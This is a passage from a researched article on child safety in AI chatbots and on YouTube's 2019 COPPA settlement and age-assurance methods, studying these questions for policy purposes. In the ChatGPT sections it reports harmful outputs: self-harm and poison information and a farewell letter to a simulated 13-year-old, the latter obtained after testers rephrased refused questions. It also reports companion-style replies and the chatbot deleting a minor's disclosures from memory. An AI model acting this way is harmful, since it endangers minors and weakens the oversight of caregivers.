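The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI disagrees. It told the institute that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours, a requirement it added to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. The company argues in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. The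 institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

The older links are evidence against OpenAI's explanation, though the institute did not say how many there were. The institute's own explanation is also uncertain, because the accounts that produced alerts not only had a longer history than the new ones but also had older links and were paid rather than free. In one alert, OpenAI also told the parent that it had detected "a prompt", which suggests that a single message can be enough to trigger an alert. A better test would be to link several accounts, use them only for homework for a week, and then disclose a crisis.

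Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts after a worrying evening gets no alerts for the first three hours, and parents who never link accounts get none.

### The "unacceptable risk" rating

On 7 October the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. Its testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in the five weeks before the launch and half between 25 August and 28 September. They repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, which let them compare the replies from the two periods.

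Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 prompts on 13-year-olds' accounts.

| Share of replies that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
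| Mentioned a general medical service | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance, because ChatGPT's replies vary. The drop in hotlines is less likely to be chance, especially on some topics. The share of replies that included a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. ChatGPT also nearly stopped asking whether the user was safe. Before the launch, almost every reply to these prompts contained a question, usually a safety check, compared with 13% afterwards.

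OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the institute cannot tell how much of this the teen mode caused. The institute also did not measure how often its raters agreed, which matters because trained labellers often disagreed even about cartoons.

Some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, and it generally refused to give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The psychiatrists considered many of its crisis replies clinically sound.

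The rules against acting like a companion worked less well. Testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and everyday life before and after the launch, and most of the replies were practically the same. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, both versions replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT turned down a tester who wanted to kiss it, but it answered as a partner would when a tester asked whether it was cheating on them.

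The rating is less a judgment of ordinary use than it sounds. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, staff rate each harm by its severity and likelihood. A severe harm counts as "unacceptable" even if it is "infrequent", and good results elsewhere cannot make up for it. The institute expects a chatbot to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell short of that for suicide and self-harm, for psychosis and mania, and for eating disorders.

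Common Sense Media had already rated ChatGPT "unacceptable" for mental health support in November 2025, and the Youth AI Safety Institute considers its new rating to be the same level of risk. The new rating therefore doesn't show that the teen mode made ChatGPT more dangerous. The institute's other ratings range from "moderate" for Anthropic's Claude to "unacceptable" for Grok.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. That might make it more lenient, though its campaigning might make it stricter.

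### 120 questions from four accounts

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit that published earlier research as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran a smaller test in October 2026. Its researchers set up four accounts as minors, linked each to a parent's account, and asked 30 questions from each. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. After they made further attempts using simple ways to get past a refusal, the number rose to 98, or 82%.

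Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the harmful answers included information about self-harm and poisons, and a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's finding that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm. The two groups asked different questions and judged the answers by different standards. The center's researchers also kept trying after a refusal, though this cannot explain the 41% failure rate.

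The first figure better reflects what happens when a teenager asks once, while the second is closer to what a determined teenager might get, since rephrasing a question takes no technical skill.

Two of the four parents received no warning, as Brinsa also notes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The center says that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. Both can be true if the center counted conversations rather than parents. A parent who gets one alert after 30 alarming questions has been warned, even though most of the questions produced no alert. The first alert matters most to a parent, so two out of four is the more useful figure, although four accounts are too few to estimate a rate.

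When the center published a similar study in August 2025, OpenAI replied that conversations may start harmless and then "shift into more sensitive territory", according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. The company said its work on this was ongoing. In November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. The center says its 2025 research is helping the state's case.

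### Other tests of chatbots with minors

For its 2025 study *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate invented three 13-year-olds and wrote 20 prompts for each, about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. Researchers sent the full set of 60 prompts 20 times and reported that 53% of the 1,200 replies were harmful.

The drop from 53% to 41% does not show that ChatGPT improved, because the two tests used different questions and the researchers collected the 2025 replies through the API, the connection software developers use, rather than through accounts with a minor's age. Sending each prompt 20 times gives a better estimate of how often it produces a bad reply, but the study still covers only 60 prompts.

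Newer models are not always safer either. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* describes a test in which the center sent 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave harmful answers more often and was more likely to encourage the user to continue. The test did not involve minors' accounts.

Academic benchmarks mostly use single questions. MinorBench, which researchers at Singapore's government technology agency published in 2025, contains 299 questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer for a child. The researchers tested six models under different standing instructions, and the models varied widely in how often they refused. A benchmark like this is easy to repeat whenever a company changes its model. But a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score, and single questions don't test how a chatbot behaves an hour into a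 conversation.

Chatbots seem to do worst in longer conversations. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with thousands of messages from test accounts registered to teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. But Harrison Dupré reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that their performance "degraded dramatically" in conversations that resembled real use.

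Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found many products designed for therapy no safer than ChatGPT, and rated the popular app Wysa "unacceptable". Apps that involved licensed professionals did better. In the institute's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

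### From test scores to ordinary use

Neither the institute's test nor the center's measures how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful reply. The testers chose dangerous subjects, whereas most teenagers' messages are presumably about homework, games and other harmless things. Estimating the everyday rate would require multiplying the failure rate on dangerous questions by the share of teenagers' messages that resemble them, and only OpenAI has the data to measure that share.

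Suppose, for illustration, that one message in 1,000 resembles the center's questions. With a 41% failure rate, about four replies in 10,000 would be harmful. If ten million teenagers each sent 100 messages a week, together they would get about 410,000 harmful replies a week. Rare harm could reach many minors, as with YouTube's "needle in the haystack".

The tests could also make ChatGPT look safer than it is. Adults acting from a script may write more clearly than a frightened 14-year-old, and an hour of testing is short compared with months of daily use.

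OpenAI has added tests for under-18s to its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These tests use "challenging" cases, so they do not measure everyday risk either. The company released its first report on teenagers' use in October, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). The institute also wants OpenAI to give outside researchers its safety results and data for building better tests. Independent reviewers could answer the question of frequency directly by checking a random sample of teenagers' conversations with names removed.

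### Why a conversation is harder to classify than a video

In a 2019 study of YouTube, three people could watch the same cartoon and vote on a label. A chatbot conversation isn't complete until the user stops writing, so reviewers can vote on the whole conversation only after any harm has happened.

A conversation's meaning also builds up over many messages. Suppose a 15-year-old writes on Monday that she has given away her guitar, and on Thursday asks for help with a nice letter to her best friend. A classifier that checks one message at a time would flag neither. If it checks her whole history, it may connect the two as possible signs of suicide risk, but it must also process hundreds of messages about chemistry and football, which takes more computing and turns up innocent coincidences.

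Users also take back what they have told the chatbot. One of the institute's testers described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then wrote that it had been a joke. ChatGPT replied that it had removed those disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. The tester had asked it not to tell anyone, and under OpenAI's rules, the model should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. Deleting the disclosures also leaves less evidence for any classifier that checks the conversation later.

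Starting a new chat can also hide how long a teenager has been using ChatGPT. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers got only two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They got none in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts spread over several chats. OpenAI's software apparently measured the length of each chat rather than total time on the app.

Even a small failure rate matters over a long conversation. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 200 is

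1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A heavy user could get 200 replies in a day. But the failures are not independent, because the model generates each reply from the conversation so far. Once it has complied with a dangerous request, its next reply is more likely to be unsafe too. The risk also varies between users, because some teenagers return to the same dangerous subject every night while others never mention it.

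Suppose instead that 99% of teenagers get no harmful replies and the remaining 1% get them half the time. The average is still 0.5%, but over 200 replies, that 1% see about 100 harmful ones each and everyone else sees none. An average failure rate can therefore be the same whether nearly everyone faces a small risk or a few face a serious one. The second pattern is probably closer to the truth, and the teenagers at serious risk are likely to be those who were already struggling.

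False alarms build up in the same way. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a teenager who sends 200 harmless messages has an 18% chance of triggering a false alarm, again assuming the errors are independent. If every false alarm went to a parent, many families would soon stop reading the alerts. OpenAI could reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence before alerting a parent, but it would then miss some teenagers who disclose a crisis only once.

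A correct alert to a parent can also do harm. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. YouTube does not face this problem when it removes a cartoon, because nobody at home learns what the child was watching.

### A separate app and an automatic mode

YouTube put its young viewers in a separate app. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* contrasts this with OpenAI's teen mode, which turns on automatically when ChatGPT knows or suspects that the user is a teenager.

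The automatic mode avoids one of YouTube's main problems. YouTube Kids protects children only if their families install it, and many children watch the main site on a parent's account. A teenager who gives ChatGPT her real age gets the safeguards even if her parents have never heard of them. The institute argues that good defaults matter because parental controls do little for most families, who don't understand them or never turn them on.

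A separate app for minors lets parents see which version their child is using. Parents cannot easily tell which version of ChatGPT is on the screen, and the replies may mislead them. When ChatGPT answered the supposed 19-year-old as if the user were 13, a parent reading the chat might well have assumed the teen mode was on.

YouTube Kids can also offer different age groups different videos, and parents can limit a child to channels that people have approved. Open-ended chat has no equivalent to the approved list, but it can treat age groups differently. The institute found no meaningful difference between ChatGPT's treatment of 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. OpenAI could add one fairly easily, for example by using simpler language for younger users. After the launch, replies to mental-health prompts became about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade, which many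 13-year-olds are in, to tenth.

### What outsiders can inspect

Most of what is known about YouTube's failures comes from people outside the company. Parents, reporters and academics could open the same videos children had seen and return later to see which ones YouTube had removed.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with teenagers' chats. Researchers have to create their own conversations, and the same prompt may get a different reply the next day. They can still run controlled comparisons, as the institute did when it repeated its prompts after the launch. But they cannot find out how the model responded to real teenagers unless families share their chats, as some have done in lawsuits, or OpenAI provides the data.

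Teenagers may confide in ChatGPT, so there is good reason to keep their chats private, even from researchers. But this means the public depends on OpenAI to find and fix problems that outsiders could have found on a video site.

Reporting individual replies has not helped much. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* that it reported harmful ChatGPT replies to OpenAI and mostly heard nothing back. Deleting a single reply would protect hardly anyone. To prevent similar replies, OpenAI has to change the model or its filters, and outsiders can check whether the change worked only by running their tests again.

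## The 2019 YouTube settlement and the "made for kids" label

Outside testers can examine only the product, but a regulator can also demand the company's documents. In September 2019 the FTC and New York's attorney general used Google's sales presentations in a complaint about children's privacy on YouTube. As a result, everyone who uploads a video to YouTube now has to declare whether it is for children.

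### What Google told Mattel and Hasbro

According to the FTC, Google and YouTube promoted YouTube's popularity with children in sales presentations to toy companies. They told Mattel, which makes Barbie, that YouTube was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11" compared with the top television channels. They told Hasbro, which makes My Little Pony, that it was the "#1 website regularly visited by kids". Yet YouTube described itself as a general-audience site, and nobody under 13 could open a Google account. YouTube also told an advertising company that it had no users under 13 and that channels on its site therefore did not need to comply with COPPA.

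YouTube used cookies to track people who watched children's channels and show them personalised advertisements, without the parental consent that COPPA requires. The FTC argued that each channel counts as an online service of its own, that some channels are directed to children, and that YouTube knew which ones, rather than trying to prove that YouTube knew the age of any particular viewer. *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson* (2019) describes this argument as a new way of applying the law. Simons chaired the FTC, and he and Wilson were two of the three commissioners who voted for the settlement.

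There was strong evidence that YouTube knew which videos were for children. Channel owners had told YouTube that their videos were for children, and its rating system had marked millions of videos "Y", for ages 0 to 7. Its staff had also hand-picked videos from the main site to feature in YouTube Kids. The same nursery rhyme could therefore play without personalised advertising in the app but with it on the main site.

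According to Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids*, a coalition of advocacy groups filed a complaint with the FTC in 2018 that accused Google of knowingly profiting from children's data. Google and YouTube later negotiated a court order with the FTC and New York, in which they neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

### The penalty and the two dissents

Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, of which $136 million went to the FTC and $34 million to New York. The total was almost 30 times the largest earlier COPPA penalty. The companies had four months to build a system for channel owners to mark videos as directed to children. They also had to tell owners about COPPA, give annual training to the staff who dealt with owners, and get parents' consent before collecting children's data.

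The commissioners approved the settlement 3–2. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) argued that Google would still profit from breaking the law. The public version redacts the revenue figures, so outsiders cannot check his estimate. He pointed out that in a 2012 case the FTC had fined Google more than five times what it gained. He also complained that the FTC investigated executives of small companies but not Google's. Analysts valued YouTube at about $180 billion in 2018, roughly a thousand times the penalty.

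Simons and Wilson replied that the penalty did exceed Google's gains. They counted only revenue from channels that Google actually knew were for children, because the FTC would have had to prove that knowledge for each channel in court. On this reasoning, a company that knows less about its audience faces a smaller fine.

The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, was more concerned that uploaders would lie about whether their videos were for children. In Slaughter (2019), *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, she compared the order to a fence with "only three sides", because it did not require YouTube to check what uploaders declared. YouTube had more than 23 million channels, many of them outside the United States and hard for the FTC to reach. Declaring that a video was for children would cost both the uploader and YouTube money, since YouTube kept 45% of the advertising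 revenue. Slaughter wanted the order to require a classifier that would look for mislabelled children's videos, and noted that YouTube already had software that sorted videos by age.

Simons and Wilson called this an "empty gesture". They thought YouTube could satisfy the requirement with a classifier it had put little effort into, which would give parents a false sense of security and wrongly restrict some videos meant for adults. They planned to have the FTC inspect channels itself. But their concern about weak compliance applies to almost any safeguard a regulator might require. The order could have set a maximum error rate and required an outside auditor to check a random sample of videos.

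### How the label works

YouTube introduced the new system worldwide in January 2020. Uploaders declare whether each video is "made for kids", or choose one setting for a whole channel. YouTube's *Determining if your content is 'Made for Kids'* lists factors to consider, such as the subject, the intended audience, and whether the video uses children's characters, songs or simple games. A video counts if children are its main audience or one of the audiences it targets. A nursery rhyme would normally count, but a lesson for hobbyists on remaking dolls would not.

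YouTube uses machine learning to look for children's videos that uploaders have not labelled. According to YouTube's *Set your channel or video's audience*, the company can override an uploader's choice in cases of "error or abuse", and the uploader can appeal once per video. YouTube built roughly what Slaughter had asked for, although the order did not require it. YouTube does not appear to have published the classifier's error rates, and it warns uploaders not to rely on the classifier to label their videos.

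Once a video has the label, YouTube turns off personalised advertising, comments, live chat, notifications and several other features, including saving the video to a playlist. YouTube can still show advertisements, but it chooses them by the video's subject rather than the viewer's history. The label also makes YouTube more likely to recommend the video alongside other children's videos.

These restrictions depend on the video, not on who is watching. YouTube treats data from anyone who watches a labelled video, including adults, as a child's data, so it does not have to find out viewers' ages. But the label does not protect children when they watch videos made for a general audience, such as a nine-year-old watching football highlights on her father's account.

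The "made for kids" label describes a video's intended audience, though it also sounds like a promise that the video is suitable. YouTube's *Watching "made for kids" content* says that the company does not automatically consider labelled videos appropriate for children. A violent imitation of Peppa Pig aimed at toddlers could therefore carry the label correctly. YouTube decides separately whether a video breaks its content rules and whether it may appear in YouTube Kids.

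### What happened to children's channels

Uploaders expected the loss of personalised advertising to ruin them, and some called it the "COPPAcalypse". Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, tested this on 5,066 popular US channels, using 1.8 million videos uploaded between July 2018 and December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 of the channels had uploaded only children's videos, 3,772 had uploaded none, and 597 had uploaded both children's and other videos.

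The researchers used the 3,772 channels without children's videos as the comparison group. They measured how much each group changed after January 2020 and attributed the difference between the groups to the settlement. If children's channels had uploaded 10% fewer videos while the others uploaded 10% more, for example, the estimated effect would be

0.9 / 1.1 − 1 ≈ −18%.

This method assumes that children's channels and the comparison group would have followed the same trend without the settlement. Their uploads had followed similar trends before it.

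The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that children's channels uploaded 18% fewer videos and received 20% fewer views than they would have without the settlement. Their share of original content fell by 9%, hand-written captions fell by 28%, and viewers' ratings (likes per view) fell by 9%. The 2024 version gives more detail on which channels lost most.

| Channels | Uploads | Views | New subscriptions |
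|---|---|---|---|
| Children's videos only | −18% | −20% | −25% |
| Smallest quarter of these | −24% | −36% | −46% |
| Largest quarter of these | −11% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Both kinds of video | −16% | −13% | −24% |

Small channels lost much more of their audience than large ones. In 2020, 17.5% of channels that had made only children's videos uploaded nothing, versus 5.1% of the comparison group.

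To measure originality, the researchers compared each video's transcript with those of the channel's earlier videos. They counted a video as original if less than half of its text was repeated. A compilation of old songs would usually fail this test, although a two-year-old might be delighted with it. Combining the falls in uploads and originality gives a fall in original output of about

1 − 0.82 × 0.91 ≈ 25%.

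Output still fell much less than advertising prices seem to have fallen. One maker of children's videos gave the researchers data showing a 73% price drop. Some channels had other income, such as toy sales. YouTube Kids had never carried personalised advertising, so the settlement did not reduce what channels earned there.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The researchers chose channels from a list made in June 2021, which left out those that had shrunk too much, so they may have understated the damage. Advertisers may also have moved money to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate it. Comparing children's channels with their own record a year earlier gave nearly the same result for uploads. The pandemic also began two months after the change, and it affected both how much children watched and how easily people could film.

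Johnson and colleagues also discuss a study by Kircher and Foerderer of 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries. It found that uploads fell less, by 9.6%, and that subscriptions to children's channels rose overall. The study left out channels that had stopped uploading, which may explain some of the difference.

### Did children lose good videos?

Children probably lost some good videos. Educational children's channels cut their uploads by almost as much as other children's channels. The loss of hand-written captions mattered too, because accurate captions help deaf children and can help others learn to read. But the research did not measure the quality of the missing videos, and YouTube already had millions of versions of "Finger Family", more than children needed.

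Lower advertising prices may also have favoured the worst videos. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful science video costs $1,000 to make and earns $2,000 from advertising, while a mass-produced nursery song costs $20 and earns $200. If advertising income falls by 70%, the science video earns $600 and loses money, while the song earns $60 and still makes a profit. The fall in originality fits this pattern.

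The campaigners who had complained to the FTC answered that the old income was never legitimate. The Center for Digital Democracy argued that video makers had built their livelihoods on a "sham" that Google created. If the tracking broke COPPA, the extra advertising money was in effect an unlawful subsidy. On this view, the number of videos it funded is the wrong baseline for judging the settlement.

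This is a good answer to the question of who was at fault, but children could still be worse off without the videos. Noah Phillips, the third commissioner to vote for the settlement, predicted in *Separate Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (2019) that children might see "less and lower quality content", but thought that protecting their privacy justified it.

Some of the loss may also have been avoidable. Johnson and colleagues point out that COPPA lets a service use an identifier to personalise its content without a parent's consent, as long as it does not use the identifier for other purposes, such as profiling the child. YouTube removed personalised recommendations and notifications as well as personalised advertising, which may have gone further than the law required. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes. But small channels lost viewers while large ones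 kept theirs, which suggests that weaker recommendations caused part of the loss, since viewers often find unfamiliar channels through recommendations.

A lawful subsidy could replace part of the lost income. YouTube promised $100 million over three years for children's videos, according to PBS. Dividing this equally among the roughly 170,000 channels that made only children's videos in January 2020 would give each about $200 a year. The fund could pay for a modest number of good programmes but could not replace the advertising money across the whole site.

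### Disney's mislabelled videos

Slaughter had expected famous brands to label their videos honestly and worried mostly about small or foreign channels. But in September 2025 the FTC announced a $10 million settlement with Disney over videos featuring characters from *Frozen*, *Toy Story* and other children's films.

According to the complaint, Disney chose one label for each channel instead of checking each video. When it uploaded a children's video to a channel marked "not made for kids", the video got the wrong label by default. YouTube could then collect data from children who watched it and show them personalised advertisements, and Disney received a share of the revenue. The FTC also said these children could read unrestricted comments and that autoplay could take them to videos not made for children.

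YouTube's checks caught at least some of Disney's mislabelled videos. In mid-2020 YouTube told Disney that it had relabelled more than 300 of them, but Disney kept labelling by channel. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that YouTube had to keep correcting similar mistakes over the next two years. Without these checks, the FTC would have depended even more on Disney's own labels, but the 300 corrections do not show how many mislabelled videos YouTube missed, on Disney's channels or anyone else's.

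A federal judge later approved the settlement. The final order, as the FTC describes it, requires Disney to run a programme that reviews whether its videos should carry the label. That duty ends if YouTube starts using age assurance that can determine the age or age group of all its users, or if it stops letting uploaders label videos as made for kids.

If YouTube knew which viewers were under 13, it could protect them whatever they watched, and Disney's labels would matter much less. The FTC said it meant the term to encourage age assurance. But Disney cannot introduce age assurance on YouTube, and YouTube was not a party to the case. The term gives Disney a reason to lobby YouTube but puts little pressure on YouTube itself to act. Age assurance would also mean assessing the age of every viewer instead of checking the labels on 300 cartoons, and some adults may not want to prove their age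 to watch a cooking video.

### The amended COPPA rule

The FTC also amended the COPPA rule, the basis for both settlements. It published the new version on 22 April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies now need a parent's separate consent before they pass a child's data to others for purposes such as targeted advertising. They may keep the data only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for, and must have a written policy on when they will delete it. The rule now also counts biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and face templates, as personal information.

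Under these changes, a chatbot company that knows a user is ten cannot keep her conversations indefinitely in case they become useful. It needs separate consent from her parent to give them to another company to train an AI model. It may also have new duties if its voice features create voiceprints.

The amendments do much less about engagement. In 2023 the FTC proposed limits on using children's data to encourage them to keep using a service, which would have been directly relevant to companion chatbots, but it left these limits out of the final rule. It also kept the actual-knowledge standard, which Congress wrote into the statute, and the rule still does not cover teenagers.

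### How a company can benefit from not knowing

YouTube lost much of its legal protection because it knew which of its videos were for children. The FTC cited as evidence that YouTube had rated videos by age and selected some for a children's app. A company that had never sorted its videos would have been harder to sue. Simons and Wilson confirm that COPPA does not generally require platforms to find out which of their content is for children, and they describe the YouTube order as the first to require a platform to do so.

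Asking uploaders whether their videos are for children may itself protect YouTube. Slaughter warned that the company could point to an uploader's false label as evidence that it did not know a video was for children. The FTC would then have to find other evidence that YouTube did know. She also questioned whether actual knowledge was the right standard for general-audience sites.

A general chatbot has no children's channels, so the FTC would usually have to show that the company knew a particular user was under 13. The user may well have told the chatbot her age. If a girl writes that she has just turned 11, the company has her statement on its servers, but perhaps no employee has read it, and it is unclear whether that counts as actual knowledge. A classifier that records her as "probably 11" would help the company protect her, but it would also strengthen the case that the company knew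 her age and owed her more protection.

A company can reduce this risk by estimating only whether users are under 18, as OpenAI does. The law gives the company little reason to look for younger children separately. There are other reasons to draw the line at 18, though, and no evidence that OpenAI chose it to avoid COPPA.

Lawmakers could instead hold companies responsible for what they should have known. Companies would then no longer benefit from not knowing which users are children, but they might respond by demanding identity documents from everyone. Lawmakers could also require companies to look for children, and promise not to penalise them for what an honest search finds as long as they then protect those children. The second approach seems better suited to chatbots, because the company already has the messages and would not need to collect much more. The 2026 state chatbot laws set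 their own standards of knowledge.

### Privacy and disturbing content

The settlement came less than two years after the Elsagate scandal over disturbing videos, but it dealt with personalised advertising based on tracking. Phillips wrote that this was the illegal harm, not what children watched. Simons and Wilson suggested in a footnote that parents worried about "negative content" could use YouTube Kids. YouTube could fully comply with the order and still show toddlers disturbing videos, such as a cartoon of Elsa having surgery, as long as the advertisements shown before them were not personalised.

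Tracking had some effect on what children saw. Slaughter noted that when a child watches on a parent's device, autoplay may choose the next video based on the parent's viewing history, and that video could be violent. Taking personal data out of recommendations for children's videos reduces that risk, but it does not help if the next video is a fake cartoon with the same label as a real one.

A chatbot company could likewise get a parent's consent, delete old conversations on time and show no advertisements, and its chatbot could still flirt with a ten-year-old without breaking COPPA. To prevent such conversations, a law has to prohibit specific chatbot behavior with minors, and somebody has to test whether the company complies.

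COPPA could nevertheless change companion chatbots more than it changed YouTube. A cartoon plays the same whether or not YouTube tracks the viewer, but a companion chatbot depends on its memory of the child. Much of that memory is personal information that the company may not collect without a parent's consent. If the FTC enforced this strictly, a company would have to get that consent or offer a chatbot that doesn't remember the child. Children would also find it harder to grow attached to a chatbot that doesn't remember them.

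The label would be hard to copy for chatbots. On a service with user-made characters, creators could declare which characters are for children, and the FTC could try arguing that an Elsa character is itself a children's service, as it argued about YouTube channels. But the same character might help one user with spelling and discuss divorce with another. General assistants such as ChatGPT have no characters to label, so a company that wants to treat children differently has to work out which users are children.

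## Age checks in practice in Australia, on YouTube and at Replika

Australia has tested age checks on a national scale since December 2025, when it banned under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. Three months later, about seven in ten of the under-16s who had held accounts still had one. Software mistakes explain only part of this, because half of those who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

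### Four methods

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and usually compares the photo on the document with a selfie, to stop a teenager from using a parent's licence. Some services accept a credit card or a mobile operator's records instead.

Facial estimation needs only a selfie or a short video. A neural network trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure, and the software compares the estimate with the age limit. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covers a trial funded by the Australian government. The systems it describes mostly give the app a yes or no and delete the picture.

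According to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026), Instagram infers age from behavioural clues such as posts about birthdays or school, who a user's friends are and when she logs in, since someone who is offline during school hours is probably at school. YouTube uses watch histories, and OpenAI also infers the ages of ChatGPT users.

With a device signal, the phone or app store sends each app the user's age band, based on the age that somebody, ideally a parent, entered when setting up the phone. The app doesn't need the user's picture or history. California has passed a law requiring these signals. Koh (2026) reports in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that since April 2026, app stores in Singapore have had to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps.

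| Method | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | A photo of an identity document, usually with a selfie | Many minors and some adults have no document, and stored copies can leak |
| Facial estimation | A picture of the user's face | Estimates are often two or three years out, and an older friend can take the selfie |
| Behavioural inference | A history of activity on the account | New accounts have no history, and shared accounts mix several people's |
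| Device signal | An age entered on the phone | The age may be false, and a child may borrow a parent's phone |

### How accurate is facial estimation?

The US standards agency, NIST, runs an ongoing test of age-estimation software that companies submit. In NIST's 2014 report, the best program was wrong by 4.3 years on average. Ten years later, six companies' programs had average errors ranging from 2.5 to 5.2 years for people aged 13 to 16, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*.

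By October 2024 the British company Yoti had reduced its average error for this group to 1.88 years. But Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* also reports that the program put only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in the right age band, and that it wrongly put about 8% of 8- to 12-year-olds in the same band. Yoti has since submitted a newer version, so the best programs are probably somewhat better now.

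Average error is a poor guide to accuracy near an age limit. The Australian trial tested that accuracy directly, mostly on school students. The table shows how often six providers' software judged people to be 16 or over.

| True age | Judged 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

A typical 15-year-old is about 15 and a half, so fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed if the estimates had been right on average. The software must therefore have tended to overestimate their ages. These figures leave out two providers whose results at this age limit were consistently poor. The trial's text gives lower error rates for 16- and 17-year-olds than its table does, without explaining the difference.

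Software did no better at the age limit of 13, which matters for COPPA. The trial's table shows that it passed 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds, but the trial's text describes both groups as "reliably rejected".

The usual remedy is a buffer around the age limit, within which users need a second check. A service with a limit of 18 might accept anyone who looks 21 or over, reject anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for a document. For a limit of 16, the trial found that a service would have to set the pass mark at about 19 or 20 to stop almost all under-16s from passing. Most 16- and 17-year-olds would then need a second check, and they are less likely than adults to have the documents for it.

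Accuracy also varies between groups. The average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years, or 18% higher, for those with the darkest. The trial judged this acceptable because no group's error was more than 25% above the average. However, it did not compare how often each group wrongly passed or failed at an age limit. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes an analysis by the Guardian, which found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The trial had too few Indigenous participants to determine whether it is less accurate for them.

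### One million users

Suppose a companion chatbot has one million users, of whom 10% are minors, and its age check misses 10% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The company would miss 10,000 of the 100,000 minors and restrict 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. The check would flag 135,000 people in total, and a third of them would be adults.

The company can make the check stricter, but then it restricts more adults. The second row below is for a hypothetical setting that misses 2% of minors and flags 15% of adults. The third is for the original check in a hypothetical app where only 2% of users are minors, as might be the case if the app is aimed at adults.

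| | Minors who get through | Adults restricted | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original check, 10% minors | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Stricter check, 10% minors | 2,000 | 135,000 | 58% |
| Original check, 2% minors | 2,000 | 49,000 | 73% |

The harm of wrongly flagging adults as minors depends on what they lose. An adult who gets an extra reminder to take a break loses almost nothing. On a service like Character.AI, which ended open-ended chat for minors, a wrongly flagged adult could lose access to a companion of several years until she proved her age.

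### Australia's under-16 rule and YouTube

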